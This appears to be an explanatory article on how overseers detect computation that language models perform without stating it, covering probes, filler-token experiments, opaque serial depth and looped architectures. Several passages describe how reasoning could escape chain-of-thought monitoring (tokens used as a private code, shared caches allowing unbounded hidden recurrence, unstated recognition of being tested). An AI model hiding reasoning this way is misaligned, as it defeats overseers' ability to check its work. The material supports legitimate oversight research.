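# Detecting computations a language model performs but never expresses in its output

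## What it means for a model to compute something it never says

A language model is a computer program that continues text one fragment at a time. Before producing each fragment, it carries out billions of arithmetic operations whose intermediate results the reader doesn't see. Most of these results mean nothing on their own, but some are meaningful, such as the name of a country that links a question to its answer, a guess about who is asking, or a word chosen for the end of a line that the model has not yet begun. Silent computation is any result that a model works out internally and does not state in its output.

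Silent computation is a problem for overseers, the people and programs that check what a model does. The easiest way to oversee a model is to read its answer and, where there is one, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This fails when the computation that matters isn't written down, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that leading models already do useful work that leaves no interpretable trace in their text. The work does leave traces inside the model. *Reading Between the Dots* studied two large open models that solve problems while writing only dots or counting sequences, and recovered intermediate values from their internal states with 80 to 95% accuracy.

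### The machinery

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, has 94 layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions (a mechanism called attention) and partly by transforming what is already there. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass.

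Information in the model moves only from left to right. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally that, for a text x₁, …, x_T, the vector h_t at position t depends only on x₁, …, x_t. So when the model processes the word "Osaka" in a question, it may already represent "Japan", but it cannot yet represent anything that depends on later words.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes a model as split in two at any chosen layer and position. The part below the split turns text into an activation, and the part above turns that activation into an output. An overseer looking for computation the model never expresses tries to interpret the activation at the split.

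An activation is a list of a few thousand unlabelled numbers. The usual working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. An observer can then measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adding up the products. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one named property, and the simplest kind, a linear probe, does little more than this calculation. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions, so one activation can carry many concepts at once. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace the idea that concepts are directions to work by Smolensky in 1986 and cite support for it from arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and more. They know of no case in a large pretrained language model where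 a quantity that drives behaviour has a non-linear form, though there is one in small recurrent networks. Some concepts in large models need several dimensions together. The assumption has held up well, but it remains an assumption, and an observer who looks only for directions will miss any concept represented in another way.

Choosing one of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a residual stream of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 128,000 bits at a single layer and position. Much of that capacity may hold noise or copies of the prompt, but even after a heavy discount for these, a single token can convey only a small fraction of the information in the residual stream.

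### Three cases

Suppose someone asks a model which currency to take to the country where Osaka is, and the model answers "Yen". The model probably identified the country as Japan as an unstated step towards that answer, since neither the question nor the answer mentions Japan. This is the most benign case of unexpressed computation and the easiest to suspect, because the answer hints at the missing step.

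Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. The model infers from the spelling and subject that the writer is about twelve, so it praises more and criticises less than it otherwise would, but its reply doesn't mention age. An overseer who sees only that reply has almost no reason to suspect that a guess about the writer's age affected it. Safety researchers worry most about another unstated judgement, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

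Suppose a model translating a Portuguese letter dated 3 March 1962 also works out that the date fell on a Saturday. The letter doesn't mention weekdays, and erasing the result would not change a word of the translation, so the result is idle on this prompt. It counts as surplus computation only if it is idle on every prompt the overseer can try, including a follow-up question about the day of the week. The model might answer that question correctly without using the earlier result, by working out the weekday again. Strictly, erasing a surplus result leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged on every prompt tried. In practice, an overseer has to use a threshold, since almost any disturbance of an activation changes the probabilities slightly.

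*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers i, j and k and has three internal cells, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is zero times the first cell, plus one times the second, plus zero times the third. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the cells hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. An observer can read i + j off the first cell without error, but can also overwrite that cell with any number without changing the output. This is true for every possible input, because the first cell is always multiplied by zero. Nobody can go through a large language model's weights in this way, so a claim that the model computes something without using it can be checked only on the prompts someone has tried.

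### Where the boundaries lie

A model that can name the capital of Mongolia always holds that fact in its weights, the fixed numbers learned in training. While the model translates the Portuguese letter, the fact is dormant and need not appear in the activations. Silent computation covers only results that are present in the activations during a particular run, so dormant knowledge doesn't count. If a prompt mentioned Mongolia in passing, the capital might well appear in the activations, and it would then count.

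Suppose next that the weekday does change the translation, but only if the letter contains a certain odd phrase. Then the weekday is not surplus, though it would look surplus to an overseer who had not tried that phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Nobody can try them all, so an overseer can only judge something surplus for the prompts tested.

Whether a result is surplus also depends on the version of the model. A result that nothing uses today may become useful after further training, when some later layer learns to draw on it. Under the definition here, it then stops being surplus. Geiger and colleagues make the related point that an explanation of any system can fit its observed behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict what it will do on new inputs or after more learning, which is usually what people wanted to know.

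### What "computed" means

The word "computed" is hard to define because, with the weights fixed, a model's activations hold no information that its input lacks. The activations are a function of the input, and processing a message cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality). In this sense, the word "Osaka" already contains "Japan", since a reader who knows geography can infer the country from the city.

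*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that if no two sentences share the same activations in BERT, an early language model from Google, the activations contain exactly as much information about a property such as a word's grammatical role as the sentence does. In symbols, I(T; R) = I(T; S), where T is the property, R is the activations and S is the sentence. The mutual information I(T; S) is the number of bits of uncertainty about T that the sentence removes. The paper suggests that, in a certain sense, probing for such properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and calls for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

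Their premise also holds for current designs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and they found no collision in billions of comparisons across six models. (Someone can build exceptions on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.) They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at a single layer. It works from left to right, and at each position it tries candidate tokens after the text already recovered until the model produces a vector that matches the observed one.

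A decoder with unlimited computing power can find a fact in a model's activations even if the model never computed it. Such a decoder could recover the whole prompt from the activations and then work out anything that follows from it, such as the weekday of every date or the prime factors of every number. It would find the weekday even in models that cannot do calendar arithmetic. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) also warns that a decoder of unbounded power can succeed even if the rest of the network does not use the feature, or could not use it.

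Computation puts information into a more usable form. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's activations provably carry the same information as the original sentence but are far more useful in practice. *Conditional probing* (2021) attributes the difference to useful "work" that the model has already done. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) compares computing to clearing away the haystack to leave the needle. So a model has computed a result when a weak reader can extract it from the activations but could not have extracted it from the prompt.

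A commenter on Colognese's 2024 post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* imagines a model that receives a large number, the product of two primes. Suppose a linear probe on the model's activations reliably gives the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. The probe only computes a weighted sum, which cannot factor large numbers, so the model must have done all or nearly all of the factoring. The commenter concedes that the probe might do the last small step.

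Philosophers met the same problem decades ago, when Putnam and Searle argued that any physical system, such as a waterfall, carries out any computation under a suitable labelling of its states. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) responds that to choose chess moves with Niagara Falls, someone would have to encode the position as a state of the water and decode the outcome as a move, and this translation would almost certainly do all the computation needed to choose the move. The claim that a system plays chess has content only if the translation is too weak to play chess by itself. Geiger and colleagues report a related result for neural networks, a theorem by Sutter and others that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the translation, every network implements every algorithm.

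Every detection claim is relative to a decoder with limited computational power. For example, "the weekday is there at layer 20" means that a linear probe can extract the weekday at layer 20 but could not extract it from the date as written. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea as usable information, which, unlike ordinary information, can be created by computation.

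A weak probe can miss information that is present in a model's activations. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, took maths word problems and made ten copies of each that differed in one digit, so that any difference in later activations had to come from that digit. A probe that compared the copies identified the digit at the last token of the prompt 79 to 88% of the time on average in three of four models. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12 to 27% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Irrelevant numbers and colour words also left traces at the last token, so a probe that seems to detect a computed value may be detecting the inputs and combining them itself.

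Even a weak probe can decode a quantity that the model has not learned to compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) to output a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. Some intermediate quantities from the textbook method were nearly as readable in networks with random weights as in the trained ones. Probing therefore needs two baselines, the same probe applied to the raw input and to an untrained network.

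### What a finding has to state

A finding about silent computation has to specify what the result is, where and when the model holds it, and whether the model uses it. "The model secretly knows the date was a Saturday" is too vague to check. A complete finding might be that, on letters with a date, a linear probe can tell Saturdays from other days at layer 20, at the last token of the date, and that swapping in the activation from a Tuesday letter changes nothing that follows.

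The last clause depends on the distinction between decodable and used results. A result is decodable if an observer can read it from the activations, and used if the model's later processing depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites an example from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

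Merin's two-hop experiment shows that information can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its answer. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", and it never wrote the country. Merin replaced the activation at the city's last token with one from a city in another country. The answer switched to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts, so the model uses the information at that token. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country almost perfectly (92 to 100% from layer 12 on), but the same replacement there had no effect on the answer through layer 20. Both positions hold the same content, and a probe alone could not have shown that the answer depends only on the one at the city.

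Darade and Thorat found a similar split in their small transformers between what a probe can read and what the output uses. At the position that holds D, the number of the requested digit, a linear probe could read the quotient of N and B^D very well. If the output used that quotient, replacing the signals it receives from that position with those from a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. Signals from a prompt with a different D switched the answer to the other prompt's in 99.84% of cases. Along that route, the output uses D but not the quotient. The reverse also occurs. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain middle-layer activations flips the answer, although probes recover little of the count from them.

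Harding proposes a stricter standard for saying that a component of a model represents a property. The component must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the component to get the property wrong. The third condition is useful here because a finding should describe what the model has concluded, and a model can mistake a tester for an ordinary user. The second condition cannot be part of the definition here, because it would exclude surplus computation, which the model does not use for its task and which is the hardest case for an overseer.

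### Hidden cognition, an earlier definition

Colognese's post was an early attempt to define the subject, which it called "hidden cognition". A system performs hidden cognition if it solves some task to produce an output and an overseer cannot detect this from its inputs and outputs alone. Colognese then gives two properties. At some point the system produces an outcome that results from the earlier computation, and nobody could have predicted that outcome by watching the system's external behaviour beforehand. The aim is to detect such computation early enough to prevent harm. For example, an AI that runs a city's power grid might begin to favour its own efficiency over the city's needs, and the overseer would want to know before the power fails.

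The definition of silent computation differs from Colognese's in two ways. First, it does not require an outcome, so it includes surplus computation, which Colognese's excludes. Baherwani and colleagues also exclude it, because their "invisible reasoning" has to be consequential. Second, it depends on what is stated in the model's output, whereas Colognese's depends on what an overseer can detect. This second difference avoids a problem with one of Colognese's examples, in which a chatbot instructed to end each answer with a related animal fact follows an explanation of rainbows with a remark about butterflies' eyes. Colognese says we can deduce from this behaviour that the model did some hidden work to choose the fact. But if the behaviour reveals the work, it is hard to see how the work is hidden under Colognese's definition. The work is certainly silent, because the output contains no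 explanation of how the model chose the fact.

### Whether surplus computation is worth looking for

A result that the model computes may matter to an overseer even if it has no effect in any test, because the tests cover only the prompts tried and the current version of the model. The model might use the result in a rare situation that the tests missed, or later training could cause the model to use it.

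Safety training may produce such results. A commenter on Colognese's post proposes training a model to solve packing problems, training a probe to read the solution from its activations, then training the model to refuse all such problems and checking whether the probe still works. If it does, the refusal training has stopped the model from stating the answer but not from computing it, and an overseer who reads only the text would wrongly conclude that the training had stopped both. The commenter and at least one other participant expected the probe to keep working. The commenter adds that if one linear layer is enough to extract a dangerous result, the model might itself contain such a layer.

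There is a good argument, however, that computation with no effect on a model's outputs should be rare and short-lived. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the score of the model's outputs. If a weight serves only a result that never affects any output, that adjustment is exactly zero, so training does nothing to maintain the weight. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, and other tasks compete for the same capacity.

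The argument holds for a mechanism that has no other use, but most mechanisms have several. A mechanism that works out countries for the prompts that need them will probably also run on prompts that don't. Some results also arise without training, as the quantities that can be read from Darade and Thorat's untrained networks suggest.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the closest thing to direct evidence in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial school maths problems, each of which defines many quantities in terms of one another and asks for one. The worked solutions in the training data computed only the quantities needed, and the model learned to write equally short ones. Yet probes identified which quantities depended on which with about 98% accuracy or better, even for quantities irrelevant to the question. Accuracy was about as high when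 the question came first as when it came last, so preparation for a question the model hadn't yet seen probably doesn't fully explain the result.

This is evidence against the idea that training leaves a model with only what its outputs require, but it does not establish surplus computation. Ye and colleagues did not erase the dependencies to see whether the solutions changed. Their probing method also appends the names of the two quantities to the problem before taking a reading, so the model may do part of the computation only because the names were added. The withering argument still looks persuasive against elaborate computation that never affects any output. It gives little reason to rule out results that affect no output on the test set but do affect outputs on other prompts, because training can favor keeping those. Outputs on the test set cannot distinguish such results from ones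 that never affect any output.

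## Measuring how much a model can compute without writing it down

An overseer looking for silent computation first needs an idea of how much a model could do, because a model that can work out only one unstated fact at a time requires a different search from one that can work through a plan. If a model solves a problem without writing any reasoning, it can do at least that much work silently, which gives a lower bound. The architecture sets an upper bound by limiting how many sequential steps the model can perform before it has to produce a token. These bounds describe the model's capacity but don't provide evidence about what it computes in a particular conversation.

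### Tasks completed with no written reasoning

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses the lower bound in human working time. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and questions relevant to safety. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop each model from writing any reasoning before its answer.

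The researchers then estimated each question's difficulty by how long a person would take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and relied on estimates from the model Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a second measure, they gave an older reasoning model, o3-mini, eight attempts at each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

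For each model, they fitted a curve of the chance of success against task difficulty, measured as the time t a person needs. The curve is 1/(1 + e^−(b + a·ln t)), where a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The 50% time horizon is the t at which this chance is one half, which is e^(−b/a).

GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier estimate, for models allowed to write out their reasoning on agentic software tasks, was a doubling every 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

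They call their figure a lower bound for two reasons. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so the unfamiliar format may hold them back, and better prompting might raise their scores. A model might also learn to encode reasoning in text that looks innocent, which the test doesn't measure. But the figure could also be too high, because some of the questions test recall, and a model that remembers a fact doesn't need the minutes of work that a person might. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under one minute to 62 minutes.

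They suggest that three minutes may be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but they doubt that it is enough to form complex long-term plans to gain power. An overseer of a model like GPT-5.5 should therefore consider unwritten judgements of this kind more likely than unwritten long-term plans.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is too strong for these benchmarks to measure well. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks puts the horizon at 2.5 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no useful upper bound. To constrain the fit, the post adds ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on which Astra is assumed to fail every question. This lowers the estimate to 19 minutes,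 with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. The post's final estimate is "probably around 15-40 mins", and its summary cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes from maths alone.

That estimate depends mostly on the imaginary benchmarks. With one of them instead of ten, the median estimate is over an hour. A commenter on the post would not be surprised if Astra solved 60% of real tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and prefers to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That seems right, because Astra's success falls so slowly with task length that a single horizon describes it badly. In the fit to the real benchmarks, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about 17%, and the success rate falls from 80% at one minute to 50% at 150 minutes. Adding the imaginary benchmarks moves the 80% point only from 60 to about 90 seconds, so it is the safer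 figure to quote, although its interval is also wide.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 on the same questions doesn't depend on any curve. Accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths, from 28% to 92% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and from 63% to 100% on a task that chains up to ten lookups, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Ward and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028, and even the commenter's cautious lower bound is already above that.

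### Extra tokens with nothing in them

These tests made most models answer immediately. A model may compute more without writing it down if it gets extra tokens before its answer, even filler such as dots, a count from 1 to 100, or a list of animals. Each filler token after the question adds another column of activations that can use information from the question before the answer begins.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with filler in July 2026, using 1,000 problems per task. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems had two four-digit factors. Each prompt began with ten solved examples, and the model had to answer with only the number. For the comparison across models, the filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens long. It was the same for every problem, so an observer could learn nothing about the problem from it.

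| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler (%) | Multiplication, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
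| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

The paper describes its error margins as 95% intervals, but the margins printed with these scores match one standard error, about 1.6 points for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic. So changes of two or three points in the table may be noise, but the gains for Opus 4.5 are much too large to be explained that way.

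The asterisks matter most for the largest gain in the table, Opus 4.6's 30 points. Some models ignore the instruction and write out their reasoning, particularly on harder problems. The researchers discard those answers, which raises the score because the remaining problems are easier. For most models, they could prevent this by writing the start of the answer ("Answer:") themselves, so that the model had to continue with a number. The interfaces of the three asterisked models don't allow this. Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its outputs with filler, so its score of 91.7% is based only on the other 10% or so. Discarding answers can distort scores substantially. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on arithmetic when the researchers let it write out reasoning and discarded the answers where it did, but 57.0% when they prevented it from doing so.

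A test on Opus 4.5 supports the idea that the model works on the question during the filler, which a gain from filler alone doesn't prove. The test compared filler placed after the question with filler placed before it, when the model can't work on the question because it hasn't read it yet. Repeating the word "pause" added 8.9 points on multiplication when the filler came after the question, but only 1.6 when it came before. On arithmetic, it added 6.7 points after the question and lowered the score by 1.6 before it.

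A test on Qwen3-235B suggests otherwise. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. The researchers then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. In that setting, the gain can't come from the model working on the question at the filler positions. It may come from a change in token positions or in how the model spreads its attention. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Opus 4.5, because it requires access to the model's internals.

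The kind of filler also matters. Among 17 kinds, nearly all helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most when it was given no solved examples helped it most when it was given five or ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because it produced long outputs instead of using the short answer format. Seeing no gain from one kind of filler therefore reveals little about a model's capacity.

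Baherwani and colleagues also gave the model a second condition to check. The system prompt told it to answer "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Opus 4.5 answered "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, while its accuracy on the other multiplications stayed the same. Filler produced no significant gain on harder conditions based on remainders after division by 3 or 7. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on odd products, but its multiplication became much less accurate.

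The paper calls this a hidden goal, but the condition is in the prompt and "N/A" reveals the result of the check, so only the check itself is unstated. The check is also easy, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, which can be determined from their last digits without multiplying. The result shows that filler can help with a second silent task alongside the first, but not that a model is pursuing an aim of its own.

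Filler also helps Astra on some tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that 500 counting tokens raised its score on competition maths by 12.4 points, from 77.1%, but ten counting tokens lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about scheming by 14.2 points. Horizons measured without filler can therefore understate what a model can do on some tasks, and the overseer should try several kinds and lengths of filler. Finding out what the model computes over the filler requires the decoding methods described in the section on lenses.

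### Opaque serial depth

The upper bound follows from the fact that information moves only upward through a transformer's layers within one forward pass. To use a result from the top layer in further computation, the model has to turn it into a token and start the next pass. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies how much a model can compute without writing it down by treating the model as a circuit, a network of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path through it, which is also the time the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. Since many circuits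 can compute the same function, the paper defines a neural network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function as the network and whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. Without that size limit, a huge table listing the answer to every input would count as a shallow circuit.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that a person can read, which are the tokens in an ordinary language model. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any stretch of computation between readable points. For a model that writes its reasoning in words, this is the depth of one forward pass, however long the written reasoning is.

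Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The main rule for counting depth is that adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden layers of four cells each, and one output. Each cell in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each cell in the second layer takes one step to multiply four values by weights in parallel, two to add them, and one to apply the function. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

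The same count works for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Its residual stream has 1,152 numbers, so a sum over them takes 11 steps. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. The longest path through such a layer consists of:

- 45 steps of simple arithmetic;
- seven sums over the residual stream, at 11 steps each;
- two sums over the 256 numbers inside an attention head, at 8 steps each;
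- one sum over the 6,912 numbers in the layer's wider inner part, at 13 steps;
- two sums over the 512 tokens, at 9 steps each.

That makes 169 steps. The other four layers attend to the whole text. At the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens, their two sums over tokens take 15 steps each, so each of these layers has a depth of 181. The total depth of the layers is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442. Reading the input token and producing the output add 48, which brings the bound to 4,490. The bounds for the larger models in the family are 6,206 (34 layers), 8,754 (48 layers) and 11,662 (62 layers).

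These totals count additions and multiplications, so 4,490 steps are not comparable to 4,490 steps of an argument, and no formula converts them into minutes of human work. The bound limits only the length of a chain of dependent steps, not how many chains run in parallel. Filler tokens, for example, give a transformer more positions to work at in parallel but add almost nothing to the depth, because any path across those positions still goes through the same layers. A model with a low bound could still hold thousands of separate results that it never writes down.

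The bound assumes that people can read the tokens. If training taught a model to use ordinary words as a private code, the opaque computation would extend across many tokens, and the calculated depth would be too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to check. One is to test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens alone. The other is to examine what training rewarded, because tokens whose meaning the model first learned from human text should keep that meaning unless later training strongly rewards using them differently.

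Redwood Research has drawn up a working version, called NLS depth, for AI companies to report. Under its rule, a token counts as readable if the model first learned it by imitating material that people understand, including code and images, and if no later design change makes the model treat it as some other kind of data. Reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a token, even if the training garbles the chain of thought. The rule gives up some accuracy so that a company can calculate NLS depth before it trains a model.

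The version also allows more powerful gates, each of which may compute any function of two 32-bit values. By this count Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954, so the two sets of figures can't go on the same scale. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers in the residual stream and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers in the stream and a context of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling its context would add only 100, while doubling its layers would double the total.

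No open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling doubles depth only every three to four years. Time horizons without written reasoning have doubled about every year, so most of their growth probably comes from models using their depth better.

The count can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets about 12,200 steps of depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights. Nobody thinks the routine can hide a plan, and Redwood Research treats the result as a flaw in its definition. A company that reports its depth should also say which operations the steps come from.

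### Recurrent depth and the case of Astra

A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs a block of layers several times before it produces a token, feeding the output of each round directly into the next. If a model repeats its whole stack k times, its opaque serial depth is about k times as large. For example, running the layers of Gemma 3 1B ten times would raise their contribution to the depth from 4,442 to 44,420 without adding any weights.

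Looping doesn't always make a model deeper than usual, since two rounds through 60 layers give about the same depth as one round through 120. It weakens the bound because the number of rounds is easy to change and, in some designs, can vary from token to token. The overseer then has to know the largest number of rounds used in practice, which can't be inferred from the layer count.

A shared cache could remove the bound. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In the standard design, each layer reads only the results stored for that layer, so no stored result passes from the top layer to the bottom. If all rounds of a looped model shared one cache, the first round at a new token could read what the last round stored at the previous token. A chain of unwritten computation could then run through every round at one token and continue from the first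 round at the next, for as long as the model kept writing. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 1,000 times as long as in one pass, even though the model's output would be readable text. Redwood Research makes the general point that storing last-layer activations where the first layer can read them at the next token allows opaque recurrence of any depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar result for models that reason in a sequence of activations instead of written text. In these models, depth grows with the number of reasoning steps, so a model the size of Gemma 3 1B would reach a depth of about 4.5 million with 1,000 steps. They find no bound in terms of layers, width and tokens for a model that keeps unreadable memories between conversations.

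The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. TechCrunch's report of 2 September 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), describes the use as limited but says it will probably make the chain of thought harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worried most that later models might reason almost entirely in activations.

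OpenAI's own documents say much less about Astra's architecture. *Path to Astra* (2026) covers security tests and safeguards, and *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither mentions the architecture. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning but doesn't mention loops or layers.

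*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki promised more details later. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the original report. In the most informative statement, which Redwood Research quotes, Pachocki puts the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that figure counts every silent path, it rules out unlimited recurrence. Redwood Research still considers it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because those may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower.

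The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks the alarm is misplaced, because looping is "just a tiny architectural tweak" and doesn't necessarily hide any of the chain of thought. This fairly describes a model with a few rounds, since extra layers would also add steps the model doesn't write down. The argument is less reassuring about later models, because companies have a strong reason to add rounds. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

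Astra's large gains on chained lookups and grid puzzles would be expected from a deeper model, but better training could also produce them. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart until OpenAI publishes the architecture.

### Signs that something is being computed

A model that can do a lot of computation without writing it down may not always do so. Some measurements could suggest that a model is doing substantial unwritten computation, without showing what it is computing. An overseer could use them to decide where to apply more resource-intensive methods.

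One possible measure is how hard a model's activations are to predict. An overseer could compress the activation at each token and train a small network to guess the compressed version from the earlier ones. A larger error would mean that the model had added more new information at that token. Ideally the error would rise with the complexity of the task but not with noise in the text, which also makes the next token hard to predict. A high error on an innocent-looking passage could come from a hidden plan or from a difficult sentence, and the overseer would have to read the activations to find out which. The measure would also require access to the model's internals.

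Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another test, by Fabien Roger, that replaces a model's written reasoning with a paraphrase and checks whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader wouldn't see. Performance can also drop for ordinary reasons, such as the loss of a hedging word or a style the model isn't used to, so Roger trains the model briefly on both versions before comparing them. Unchanged performance is weak evidence of safety because the paraphrase disturbs only what the model passes along through its text. The test can't detect computation that starts and finishes within one forward pass.

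## Drawing it out through behaviour

Capacity tests indicate how much a model could work out silently. To learn what it has worked out in a particular case, an overseer can begin with black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. These range from methods that need only a chat window to ones that involve retraining the model.

### Asking

Suppose the overseer suspects that a model commenting on a short story has guessed that the writer is a child. The overseer can give the model the same story in a new conversation and ask how old the writer is. If it answers "about twelve", it can infer the age when asked, but that doesn't establish that it did so while writing its comments, or that the guess softened them. If it answers that it can't tell, it may have made no guess, or it may have learned in training to deny guessing about users.

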